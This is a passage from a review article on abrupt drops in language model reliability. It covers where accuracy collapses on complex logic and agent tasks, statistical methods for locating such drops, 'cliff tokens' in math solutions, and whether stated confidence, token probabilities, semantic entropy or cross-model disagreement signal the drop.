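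The decline seems to come from complexity and not merely from longer prompts. Among problems with about 14 to 18 premises, accuracy fell from 78% for the least complex to 50% for the most complex. Asking a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason step by step, or training it further on logic problems, raised its accuracy at most levels of complexity, but neither changed where the steep decline began. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit is intrinsic to current models, but most of the models they tested were small, and they ran the open ones in a compressed form. The strongest reasoning models of 2026 may have a limit well beyond the range of this test.

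### Losing track of a changing world

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) provides better evidence of an abrupt drop. Song and Cai studied agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions and sees the result of each. In their main task, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers. The difficulty depends on how many things the agent must track and how many conditions must hold before an action is allowed. They tested 16 combinations, with up to 40 steps and 100 attempts each.

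Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with five things to track and never with 20 or more. A finer scan placed the drop at about 14. Song and Cai called a drop a cliff only if they had statistical evidence that success had fallen by more than 30 points between neighbouring settings. They also found sharp drops when agents had to navigate a building with locked doors or call software tools in the right order.

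The 30-point test rules out the simplest gradual explanation, that each thing to track adds the same risk. Neighbouring settings differed by a factor of two in the number of things to track. Under that explanation, doubling the number would square the chance of success, so the largest possible drop would be 25 points, from 50% to 25%. But the test doesn't rule out a risk that grows. The curve derived above with *h* = 0.001 and *k* = 0.02 drops by 66 points between 100 and 200 steps, although it is far too gradual to call a cliff. A sharp drop is evidence against accumulating errors, as Song and Cai treat it, only if the error rate is constant.

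The way the task was chosen also made a cliff more likely. The researchers ran trials of several tasks and used one in the main experiment only if success dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings. Only the object-moving task met all their criteria. The main experiment therefore shows that such drops exist, but not how common they are.

Each agent kept a written record of the state of its world, which the researchers could compare with the true state at every step. In 71% to 78% of the failed attempts near the edge, depending on the task and model, the record had become mostly inaccurate before the agent tried an impossible action, typically two steps before. The agent tried an impossible action first in at most 3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the object-moving task, the match between the record and the true state fell from 84% three steps before the first impossible action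 to 39% when it happened. This order makes sense, since the agent chose its actions by consulting the record.

Song and Cai say that more capable models reach the edge later, but their figures don't consistently support this. The edge was at about 19 for GPT-4o mini and 16 for the larger GPT-4o. They use "phase transition" in the title to mean a sharp change on their grid of settings. They explicitly don't claim a physical phase transition, and they don't test whether the drop sharpens as a system grows.

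### Signs of doubt near the edge

A collapse in reliability is most dangerous if the model's confidence stays high. None of these studies recorded confidence in any form. Some contain indirect signs of doubt, but these are hard to interpret.

One possible warning sign is the amount of reasoning that a model writes. In Apple's experiments, models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then less near the collapse, most clearly in o3-mini. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar decline when they asked for a few moves at a time, and interpret it as the model implicitly recognizing that the puzzle is too hard. But when two copies of the same model worked together, they kept writing at length while they failed. A drop in reasoning also doesn't help much if the user receives a complete list of moves with no hint that it is wrong. The model that announced it would stop early gave a much clearer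 warning.

In the logic problems, accuracy fell from 95% for the shortest answers to about 40% for those above roughly 180 tokens. Length was therefore a rough guide to the risk of error, but it doesn't show whether the model had low confidence in its long answers. The option "uncertain" doesn't show this either, because in these problems it means that the premises don't settle the question, and a model can choose it with complete confidence.

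Song and Cai came closest to recording doubt. After the agent chose an action, a separate call to the model checked it for mistakes, but the result didn't affect what the agent did next. They don't report how often this check flagged a mistake in the two steps between the failure of the record and the first impossible action.

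## Locating the drop by repeated testing

Researchers use much the same method to look for a drop in reliability whether they vary task length, the rarity of a fact or the position within an answer. They order the test cases by that variable, collect many answers at each point, and estimate the model's accuracy there from the share that are correct. They then check whether accuracy falls, and how abruptly. Several published tests use too few points to show how abrupt the fall is.

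### Fitting a curve and a step

Suppose a tester collects 50 answers at each of five task lengths, with these results:

| Length | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 50 | 48 | 44 | 26 | 7 | 2 |

The fall could be a step, in which accuracy stays at one level up to some length and at a lower level beyond it. It could also follow a logistic curve. To compare the two, the tester works out how probable each makes the observed results. If the model gave *c<sub>i</sub>* correct answers out of *n<sub>i</sub>* at point *i*, and a curve predicts an accuracy of *a<sub>i</sub>* there, the curve's log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

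$$\ln \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left[\, c_i \ln a_i + (n_i - c_i)\ln(1-a_i) \,\right]$$

The best-fitting step drops from 79% to 9% between lengths 100 and 110 and has a log-likelihood of −108.0. The best-fitting logistic curve from 100% to zero has its edge at about 100 and *s* at about 5.75, which gives a transition width of 25. Its log-likelihood is −90.3, so the results are nearly 50 million times as probable under the curve as under the step.

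A shape with more parameters can fit better just because it is more flexible. A common correction is the Akaike information criterion, 2*k* − 2 ln 𝓛, where *k* is the number of parameters and lower is better. The step has three parameters (its position and two levels) and scores 222, while the logistic curve has two and scores 185. The correction is only approximate for a step, because the position of a jump doesn't behave like an ordinary parameter. A safer check is to simulate many sets of results from the fitted step, fit both shapes to each set, and count how often the logistic curve fits better by at least as much as it did on the real data.

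The conclusion in this example depends heavily on length 100, where the model was right about half the time. Without those 50 answers, the results would be only about ten times as probable under the curve as under a step. If the edge were at 105 and *s* were 0.5, accuracy would be above 99.99% at length 100 and below 0.01% at 110, and no realistic number of answers at the five lengths could distinguish the curve from a step. To measure how steep a drop is, a tester has to add test points within it.

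### Placing the samples

Answers give the most information about the position of the edge where the model is right about half the time. If accuracy follows a logistic curve from 100% to zero, the information from one answer is *a*(1 − *a*)/*s*², where *a* is the accuracy at that point and *s* is the curve's scale parameter. This is 0.25/*s*² at the edge and about 0.01/*s*² where accuracy is 99%, so one answer at the edge gives about as much information as 25 answers at 99% accuracy.

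Answers collected at the edge give no information about the steepness, *s*, because accuracy there is 50% whatever *s* is. The best places to measure *s* are where accuracy is about 92% and 8%. A tester can therefore start with widely spaced points, repeatedly halve the interval in which accuracy drops, and then collect most of the answers on either side of the edge. The final estimate should come from fresh answers.

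*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes an automatic search for questions that a given model passes about half the time. To put different models and questions on one scale, the method uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the probability that model *m* passes question *x* is

$$P(m, x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\theta_m - \beta_x)\right)}$$

where *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the model's ability and *β<sub>x</sub>* is the question's difficulty. The search saw only whether the target model passed or failed, but it generally found questions for which the fitted probability was close to one half.

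This method locates a model's edge efficiently but can't show whether the edge is a cliff, because the Rasch model assumes the same steepness for every question and every model. The search also needs questions that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which are scarce for a model as consistent as Claude Opus 5.5 was in NinjaHawk's test.

*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) also automates the choice of questions. Its system writes questions, updates its estimate of which ones the model can answer after each reply, and earns a reward when a reply reduces its uncertainty. Wang and Lu judged the resulting set of answerable and unanswerable questions comparable to sets written by people.

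### Tests with a few coarse steps

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,200 questions into four zones. The first two contain well-known and less well-known material from public question sets on trivia, science, medicine and other subjects. Questions in the third zone have an added obstacle, such as a suggested wrong answer. In one, the model is told that "jar" is plausible but incorrect, and then asked what James probably drank from (the answer is a drinking glass). The fourth zone contains unanswerable questions. Some are about invented things, such as a mural in the civic hall of a town called Alderport, and others leave out essential information, such as which of two diagnoses a doctor finally made.

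The researchers tested nine open models with up to 24 billion parameters on 1,080 of the questions, with one answer per question. The prompt allowed a model to answer or to say that it didn't know. The table gives results for four of the models, as the percentage of correct answers in the first three zones and of abstentions in the fourth:

| Model | Well-known | Less well-known | Added obstacle | Unanswerable |
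|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61 | 37 | 40 | 92 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53 | 29 | 47 | 94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46 | 31 | 18 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 29 | 40 | 11 |

Qwen3 8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on 36% of the answerable ones, compared with 6% for Qwen3.5 9B and 4% for Mistral. A test with only unanswerable questions would therefore have ranked the models wrongly. The results also depend on the prompt. With more compact instructions, Llama's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%.

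Three of the four models in the table did better in the third zone than in the second, so the zones are not a scale of increasing difficulty. Meng and colleagues define "boundary sharpness" as the abstention rate in the fourth zone minus the accuracy in the third, so a model that abstained on every question would get the highest possible score. This difference does not measure how abruptly accuracy falls, because it compares two kinds of success on two different kinds of question.

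The unanswerable questions also differed in wording from the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the letter patterns and words in 120 questions set aside for development. When given one unanswerable and one answerable question from the main test, it scored the unanswerable one higher 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were typical of the unanswerable questions. A language model could therefore have abstained because a question looked artificial, rather than because it detected that it lacked the answer. The researchers acknowledge this and don't treat a high abstention rate as proof of self-knowledge.

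They also tried to measure *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. They labelled each public question as low, medium or high risk, using signs such as how well known its subject was, and compared high-risk questions with low-risk ones of the same zone, subject and type. They could match only ten questions in each group this closely. Mistral was 10 percentage points less accurate on the high-risk questions in this comparison, but 42 points more accurate on the high-risk questions when the researchers matched only by zone. They conclude that the differences reflect the mix of questions and are not reliable evidence of contamination.

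Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, varied the amount of help in the prompt, which is a more clearly ordered variable. Baxi shortened reference texts on eight concepts, including natural selection and Newton's second law, in five levels from the full text to no text. At each level, GPT-5.1 asked nine other models for the main idea, an example and a checkable detail about the example. It then mentioned an invented expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance", and asked for an opinion on the expert's work. If a model accepted the invention, a fifth question tested how far the model would go along with it. Three models, including GPT-5.1, scored the factual accuracy of each reply from 0 to 1.

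Let *c* be the amount of compression, from 0 for the full text to 1 for none, and *F*(*c*) the average accuracy at that level. The score for the point of failure is

$$\text{HOC} = \max\{\, c : F(c) \ge 0.70 \,\}$$

Four of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 1, meaning their accuracy was still at least 70% with no text, so the test found no edge for them. The concepts are in many textbooks, and a capable model can explain them from memory. The paper's figures for one of the four, OpenAI's o4-mini, are inconsistent, because the paper also reports that its average accuracy without the text was 0.63, below the 70% threshold. The lowest score among the nine models was 0.81.

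Baxi's main finding is that a model's size does not predict its robustness, but the study is too small to show whether size matters. The correlation between size and an overall score was 0.08 across nine models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to 0.68. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of nine would reach significance at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time. Some of the sizes are also presumably estimates, because OpenAI has not published the parameter counts that Baxi lists for GPT-5 (175 billion) and o4-mini (25 billion).

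The overall score is also flawed because it penalizes models for being accurate in their least coherent replies. It multiplies the point of failure by a measure of coherence, then divides the result by a penalty that grows with this accuracy. GPT-5 was 98% accurate in such replies and scored 0.53. If it had been only 50% accurate in them and the other components had stayed the same, it would have scored 0.85. The penalty may explain why the overall score has a strong negative correlation (−0.82) with accuracy on the question about the invented expert. Baxi interprets this correlation as evidence that rejecting inventions makes a model robust, but it means that models that were more accurate on this question tended to have lower overall scores. The paper also calls GPT-5 and three other models "brittle", although they all score well above its own limit of 0.30 for that label.

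### Hunting for errors on a budget

Nobody can test a model on everything it might have learned. Wikipedia alone provided Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, with 28.8 million paragraphs of English text. Their method, *stochastic error ascent*, concentrates the search on areas where a model has already made mistakes:

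1. Pick 40 paragraphs at random from 13 subject categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, for 25 questions per paragraph.
2. Put the questions to the model, and keep as "source errors" the paragraphs on which it gets more than half wrong.
3. For each source error, find the 50 paragraphs with the most similar meaning, using a system that turns text into lists of numbers. Test 40 paragraphs drawn at random from the results.
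4. Add new source errors to the list, and drop old ones if the paragraphs they led to had an average error rate below 50%.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Twenty rounds use 20,000 questions to cover 800 paragraphs, or about 0.003% of the collection. Writing the questions cost about $30 per model. Running the model cost between $0.35 for GPT-4o mini and $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which produced long chains of reasoning even for multiple-choice questions.

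The error rate rose over the rounds for all eight models, but it barely rose when the researchers picked paragraphs at random. This suggests that errors cluster by topic. With equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% with this method and 30% with AutoBencher, an earlier automatic method. Song and colleagues also report finding about 41 times as many errors as a second method, but they counted failed paragraphs for one method and failed tasks for the other. Five students checked 1,000 questions and found that the source paragraph supported every answer.

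The method is designed to find weak areas, so testers can't use its results to estimate how often a model is wrong in general. It also doesn't locate an edge, because it moves away from paragraphs that the model handles well. A tester could adapt it by also keeping paragraphs that are similar to a source error but that the model answers correctly. The edge would lie between the two groups. However, similarity doesn't rank paragraphs from easy to hard, so measuring the width of the drop would still require another variable, such as page views.

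### Single tokens that lower the chance of success

The same procedure works within one answer if the ordered variable is the position of each token. *Cliff Tokens* applies it to mathematics problems. The model first writes one complete solution. The researchers then cut the solution off after each token in turn and have the model finish it 64 times. The share of these continuations that reach the correct answer is the estimated success probability at token *t*, written *p̂<sub>t</sub>*. They flag the token as a cliff token if

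$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t > 0.10 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The first term on the right is a fixed margin of 10 points that excludes small drops. The second comes from a one-sided two-proportion test at the 5% level. Suppose success falls from 80% to 62%. The square root is 0.079, so the test alone has a threshold of about 13 points, and the 18-point drop is significant. Adding the fixed margin raises the threshold to about 23 points, so the method does not flag the token. It would flag a fall from 80% to 56%.

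In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to factor 1,092 into primes. The correct factors are 2, 2, 3, 7 and 13, but after 2 × 2 the model wrote 7 instead of 3. Its chance of success collapsed at that token, and its final answer was 22 instead of 25. A cliff token isn't always the visible mistake. In a solution by Qwen3 4B, two cliff tokens were in different places from the arithmetic error. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected itself and reached the right answer.

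The researchers examined 1,610 solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of them. About a third of those 358 still ended with the correct answer.

To check that these tokens matter, the researchers generated fresh continuations of the incorrect solutions from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, the success rate was 60% before the token and 23% after it. Fresh continuations are useful because chance may have exaggerated the original drops. Qwen3 4B's success rate on the same problems was 38% before the token and 36% after it, although the original drops must have been at least 18 percentage points. Qwen3 4B had only four such solutions, so the true difference is unclear.

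The study also reports that each model solved every problem at least once when given 64 attempts from before the cliff token. This adds little, because a token counts as a cliff token only if the estimated chance of success just before it is at least 18%, and at that rate 64 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

### Three types of cliff token

A cliff token could simply be an unlucky draw, since the software picks tokens partly at random. To test this, the researchers checked whether each cliff token was the model's own top choice, and how widely the probability was spread over alternatives. A *deterministic* cliff token is the top choice, and the model is almost certain of it, typically with a probability above 99%. An *uncertain* one is the top choice among several plausible tokens. A *sampled-off* one is not the top choice and appears because of random sampling. The table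 shows each type's share of cliff tokens, in percent:

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Own top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 48 | 34 | 18 | 82 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30 | 42 | 28 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 25 | 53 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 29 | 62 | 38 |

Across all seven models, 38% to 82% of cliff tokens were the model's own top choice, compared with at least 95% of tokens in general. Random sampling therefore causes disproportionately many cliffs, but far from all of them. Replacing 17 sampled-off tokens in Qwen3 8B's solutions with the top choice raised the chance of success in 15 cases. Always picking the top choice would prevent sampled-off cliffs but not the other two types, which were more common in the Qwen models.

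Larger models in both families had a greater share of deterministic cliffs. These are a problem for any warning system based on token probabilities, because the model assigns a probability near 100% to a token that makes failure more likely. They are also hard to remove by training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer other tokens at the positions of uncertain cliffs, and its accuracy on the GSM8K set of school problems rose from 82.2% to 84.6%. The same training on deterministic cliffs left accuracy at 82.1%.

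### False alarms and the need for an answer key

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises too many false alarms when it is applied to every token of a long answer. In a 500-token solution where the chance of success never changes, the uncorrected two-proportion test would flag about 25 tokens. Dividing the 5% by the number of tokens, a standard correction, would limit the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the test would then flag a fall from an 80% success rate only if the rate dropped to about 50% or lower.

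The fixed margin of 10 points also lowers the false-alarm rate, by a normal approximation, to about 0.3% per token if the chance of success is steady at 50%, and to 0.1% if it is steady at 80%. Over 500 tokens, that is still 1.4 and 0.6 false alarms. The study found an average of only 0.44 cliff tokens per solution, so noise could account for a sizeable share of them. That share depends on how much of each solution the models wrote with a mid-range chance of success, because false alarms are rare when the chance is close to zero or 100%. Raising the fixed margin to 20 points cuts the number of cliff tokens from 709 to 202. The evidence that these 202 are real is much stronger, because noise would produce a drop that large at no more than about one token in 20,000.

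The method also takes a lot of computation. Sampling 64 continuations from every position in a solution of *T* tokens requires generating about 32*T*² tokens, or 8 million for a 500-token solution. The whole study took 4,047 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, about two and a half hours per solution. Testing only every fourth token takes less computation, but it missed 59% of the cliff tokens, in some cases because the chance of success recovered before the next test.

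*Forking Fast* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. It builds on *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which used statistical change-point detection to find abrupt shifts in a model's likely final answers. With many samples, the mix of final answers usually stays flat or drifts slowly over long stretches, then changes suddenly, sometimes after a single token. The newer method takes only a few samples at each position, looks for the boundaries between these stretches, and pools the samples within each one. This reduces noise, so an isolated fluctuation at one position no longer looks like a drop.

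The cliff-token method counts successes, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can help explain a failure on a benchmark but can't be used to warn someone who doesn't know the answer. It also misses problems that are beyond a model's ability from the start. Llama 3.2 1B failed all 30 problems from a difficult competition, but its attempts contained no cliff tokens because its chance of success was never above 5%.

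### Sudden gains in confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence during reasoning without an answer key. In *Confidence Leaps in LLMs*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) argue that this confidence often rises in a single leap. They divided the reasoning of three models into chunks, starting a new one at words such as "Wait" and "However". After each chunk, they made the model choose one of four options immediately and recorded the probability it gave each option. When Qwen3 32B switched to the correct option on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probability of that option rose by an average of 69 percentage points from one chunk to the next.

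Such leaps are more likely because the average covers only chains of reasoning in which the model changed its answer exactly once, and it measures the change at the switch. This excludes cases where the model favoured the right option from the start and slowly became more confident. A chunk can also be several sentences long, so a rise that looks sudden between two measurements may have been gradual within the chunk, just as a curve can look like a step when no point lies inside the transition.

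Tikhonov and colleagues also say that large leaps occur almost exclusively when a model switches to the correct answer. But they plotted the probability of the correct option, which falls or stays low when a model switches to a wrong one. Confidence in the wrong option may leap just as far, so the finding is not evidence that a leap indicates a correct answer.

The researchers tested a practical use for leaps by stopping the reasoning as soon as the probability of any option rose by more than a set amount. On the 10.6% of GPQA questions where a large enough leap occurred, this cut Qwen3 32B's reasoning by 31.5% without reducing accuracy, a reduction of roughly 3% over the whole test. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 77.6%, but the researchers chose the leap size that gave the best accuracy on the same questions, which probably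 exaggerates this gain.

The study's best evidence that the chunk before a leap matters comes from giving Qwen's partial reasoning to a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b was 42% when the reasoning stopped just before that chunk and 71% when it included the chunk. The chunk may contain a real insight, or it may state the answer, which the second model can then copy.

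Results from other studies are mixed. *PACR* (2025) reports that GPT-5 tended to rate steps with larger gains in confidence as more important to the solution. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) finds that confidence rises gradually when a model works through a problem, and is high from early on when it takes a shortcut. Both patterns can occur, since Tikhonov and colleagues found leaps at almost every point in the reasoning, and abrupt changes at different points average out to a gradual rise.

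## Whether confidence signals register the drop

A user who has a single answer and doesn't know whether it is correct can't rely on repeated testing, and needs some other sign that the model has left the range where it is reliable. The possible signs are the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers or among different models, and the model's internal activity. Several of these fall as subjects become more obscure, but they work much less well when a model is wrong about a familiar subject.

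Researchers often score confidence signals by AUROC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks the answers, so a signal can score well even if all its values are far too high.

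### Stated confidence

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. The researchers preregistered their main analyses. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on LSAT logic problems, of which they solved 59%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

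The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and American life tables supply the true probability. When the range narrowed from 20 years to 1, the models' average stated probability fell by 46 percentage points, from 80.5% to 34.2%, while the true probability fell by 82 points, from 92.0% to 9.6%.

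The models differed widely in how much their overconfidence grew with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this growth as a slope, defining difficulty as one minus the best achievable chance of success. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence doesn't fall at all. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3, an older model that stated 80% confidence on average and was right 53% of the time. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the other six models averaged 0.73.

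Part of the hard-easy effect is statistical. If confidence is a noisy reflection of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does, so it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. LifeEval is also a favourable test because the prompt reveals the difficulty. A one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year range. But a string of 330 letters looks much like one of 300, so a model that can count only the shorter one may have no reason to lower its confidence on the longer one.

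In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and rated each problem's difficulty. They recognised the hardest problems, but their ratings barely tracked their success on the rest. Adding a misleading detail lowered their accuracy most on problems they had rated as easy. Part of this pattern is unsurprising, since a model that already fails a problem can't do much worse on it.

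In at least one model, stated confidence depended almost entirely on the format of the prompt. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B the hospital records of 300 patients and asked whether each had acute kidney injury. Some prompts included four solved examples, and some included the five facts that most influenced the prediction of XGBoost, a conventional statistical program that the researchers had trained on 8,000 other records.

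| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 49.0% | 85.6% |
| Record and XGBoost's evidence | 52.0% | 85.6% |
| Record and solved examples | 68.3% | 93.7% |
| Record, examples and evidence | 75.3% | 93.9% |

With the solved examples, Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53. Its confidence was 94% for the patients who were easiest for XGBoost and 93% for those who were hardest, while its accuracy fell from 65% to 54%.

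This is good evidence that stated confidence can be almost worthless, but results from a single model with 7 billion parameters can't show how common the problem is. Reading tables of coded laboratory results is also an unusual task for a language model. Qwen missed every case of kidney injury when given only the record, so it probably gave nearly every patient the same prediction as well as the same confidence. The reasoning models' results on LifeEval show that other models can do far better.

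Models also rate their own answers too generously. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on the confidence measure used, the total averaged between 135% and 243% when the user proposed the options, and between 198% and 315% when the same options appeared as the model's own answers.

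### Token probability and semantic entropy

Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models and found that they were about as well calibrated, though token probabilities were usually higher. They also point out that the comparison is flawed because the models reasoned before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is very likely to come next even if the reasoning is wrong.

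Agreement among repeated answers avoids this flaw if the model reasons afresh each time. But the same answer can appear in different words, so a simple count of identical replies underestimates agreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*, the simplest version of the measure is

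$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers three questions about people's birthplaces ten times each:

| The ten answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (4), "It was Paris" (3), "In Paris, France" (2), "Lyon" (1) | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| "Paris" (4), "Lyon" (3), "Nice" (2), "Lille" (1) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| "Lyon" (10) | 0 | 0 |

The first two sets of answers are equally uncertain when compared by wording, but the first is nearly unanimous in meaning, while the second is close to guesswork. The third set gets the lowest possible entropy even if the person was born in Paris.

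Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that are arbitrary, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for one person. It should rise at a cliff where a model starts to guess, but it will stay low if the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Confident answers that repeat

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by token probability and agreement to predict which scores will catch them:

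| | Answer varies | Same answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Agreement catches the error | Neither catches it |
| **Low token probability** | Both catch it | Token probability catches it |

A second language model used as a judge might catch errors that the other two signals miss, but only if it is more accurate than the first model on the subject.

Chauhan tested 15 confidence scores, based on agreement, token probability or a judge, on answers from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On trivia questions, the best score of each kind had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84 for Llama, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. On 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, the models made up answers to between 88% and 93%, and all three kinds of score failed, with no AUROC above 0.59 for any model.

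For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 confidence scores had an AUROC below 0.5. The lowest was 0.33, for P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. P(True) had been the best score for GPT-4o on trivia. Only about 47 of GPT-4o's replies to the SelfAware questions were acceptable, so chance could move an AUROC by about 0.09 in either direction, and many of the scores may be no different from guessing. But 0.33 is too low to be chance. GPT-4o tended to be more confident that its answers were true when it had made them up.

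Chauhan attributes the scores' failure to the models repeating the same fabrication with high probability, which leaves no variation to detect. The evidence for this is reasonable for Llama, since 62% of its answers were both confident and consistent. It is weak for the other two models, because Chauhan sorted their answers by a measure of exact agreement that was zero for every question and so couldn't show that a model repeated itself. The scores clearly failed on these questions, but the reason may differ between models.

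The questions in SelfAware are an extreme case because they have no known answer. On more ordinary questions, confidence usually seems to fall along with accuracy as subjects become rarer. 87% of Llama's answers about popular subjects were both confident and consistent, compared with 13% of its answers about rare ones. For GPT-4o, the shares were 67% and 30%. These shares include correct answers, and only 45 questions were about popular subjects.

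*Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes addressing high-confidence errors by combining output uncertainty with a measure of how stable an answer remains over several randomised passes through the model. The combination did better than output uncertainty alone on three question sets.

### Questions about related facts

Another way to test an answer is to change the conditions and see whether the model still gives it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. In those attempts the model always named Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other agents agreeing on Palis. Misleading context of this kind lowered accuracy on the 995 questions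 from 100% to 33.8%.

Xu and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict which answers hold up. Theirs, called neighbour-consistency belief, also uses questions about related facts, about eight for each original question. If *p*\* is the share of correct answers to the original question and *p<sub>i</sub>* the share for related question *i*, out of *m*, the score is

$$S = p^{*}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

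A model that is always right about the original fact, and right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time about four related facts, scores 0.77. If there is even one related fact it never gets right, it scores zero.

The researchers then compared high-scoring and low-scoring facts that the model had answered correctly every time. When the prompt included misleading statements from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 18% on the top 35% of facts and by 29% on the bottom 35%. In three other models the gap was also about 10 or 11 percentage points. These losses are much smaller than the drop to 33.8%, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the kind of interference. Accuracy also fell gradually as more agents gave the wrong answer, from 76% to 60% for the low-scoring facts and from 90% to 80% for the high-scoring ones.

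Training can make a model's knowledge more robust. In one experiment, researchers took 100 facts that Qwen 2.5 32B didn't know and trained it to give the same answer whatever text surrounded the question. Its accuracy with interfering text was 61%, compared with 33% for the better of two ordinary training methods.

Neighbour consistency is hard to use as a warning signal because computing the score requires more than 100 replies per fact, as well as the correct answers to the original question and all the related ones. The main comparison also covered only facts that the models already answered correctly, so it shows which correct answers are fragile but not which answers are wrong.

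### Disagreement between models

A user can also ask other models the same question. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a method, developed by Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues, that compares the meaning of a model's answer with the answers of a small group of models of similar size. The researchers tried several ways of choosing the group, and the simplest, taking models from different companies, worked best. The method adds the disagreement between models to a measure of how much the model's own answers differ from one another. Across ten kinds of task, the sum identified unreliable answers better than either measure alone. Disagreement between models worked best on questions with a single correct answer.

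*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports results for five small models on AmbigQA, a set of questions that can have more than one reasonable reading. Disagreement between models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.64 by itself, so it was close to useless for most of them. Self-disagreement averaged 0.72, and the sum of the two averaged 0.75, a modest gain. The sum was better than self-disagreement for four models and slightly worse for Llama 3.1 8B.

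Dasula and colleagues got a larger gain by comparing Qwen with XGBoost. They trained a calibrator on both models' confidence and on how much the models differed in which facts about a patient mattered most. The calibrator predicted whether Qwen was right with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence. The improvement depends on a second model that is already good at the task.

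Disagreement between models can indicate that one of them has reached an edge, but not which one. In Dai and Fan's counting test, a string of 200 letters is past the edge for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for Claude Fable 5, so their counts would usually differ. The disagreement would correctly warn that GPT-5.6 Sol's count is unreliable, but it would also raise a false alarm about Claude Fable 5's. Two models that have learned the same misconception will agree, so comparing their answers gives no warning.

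### Signals from inside the model

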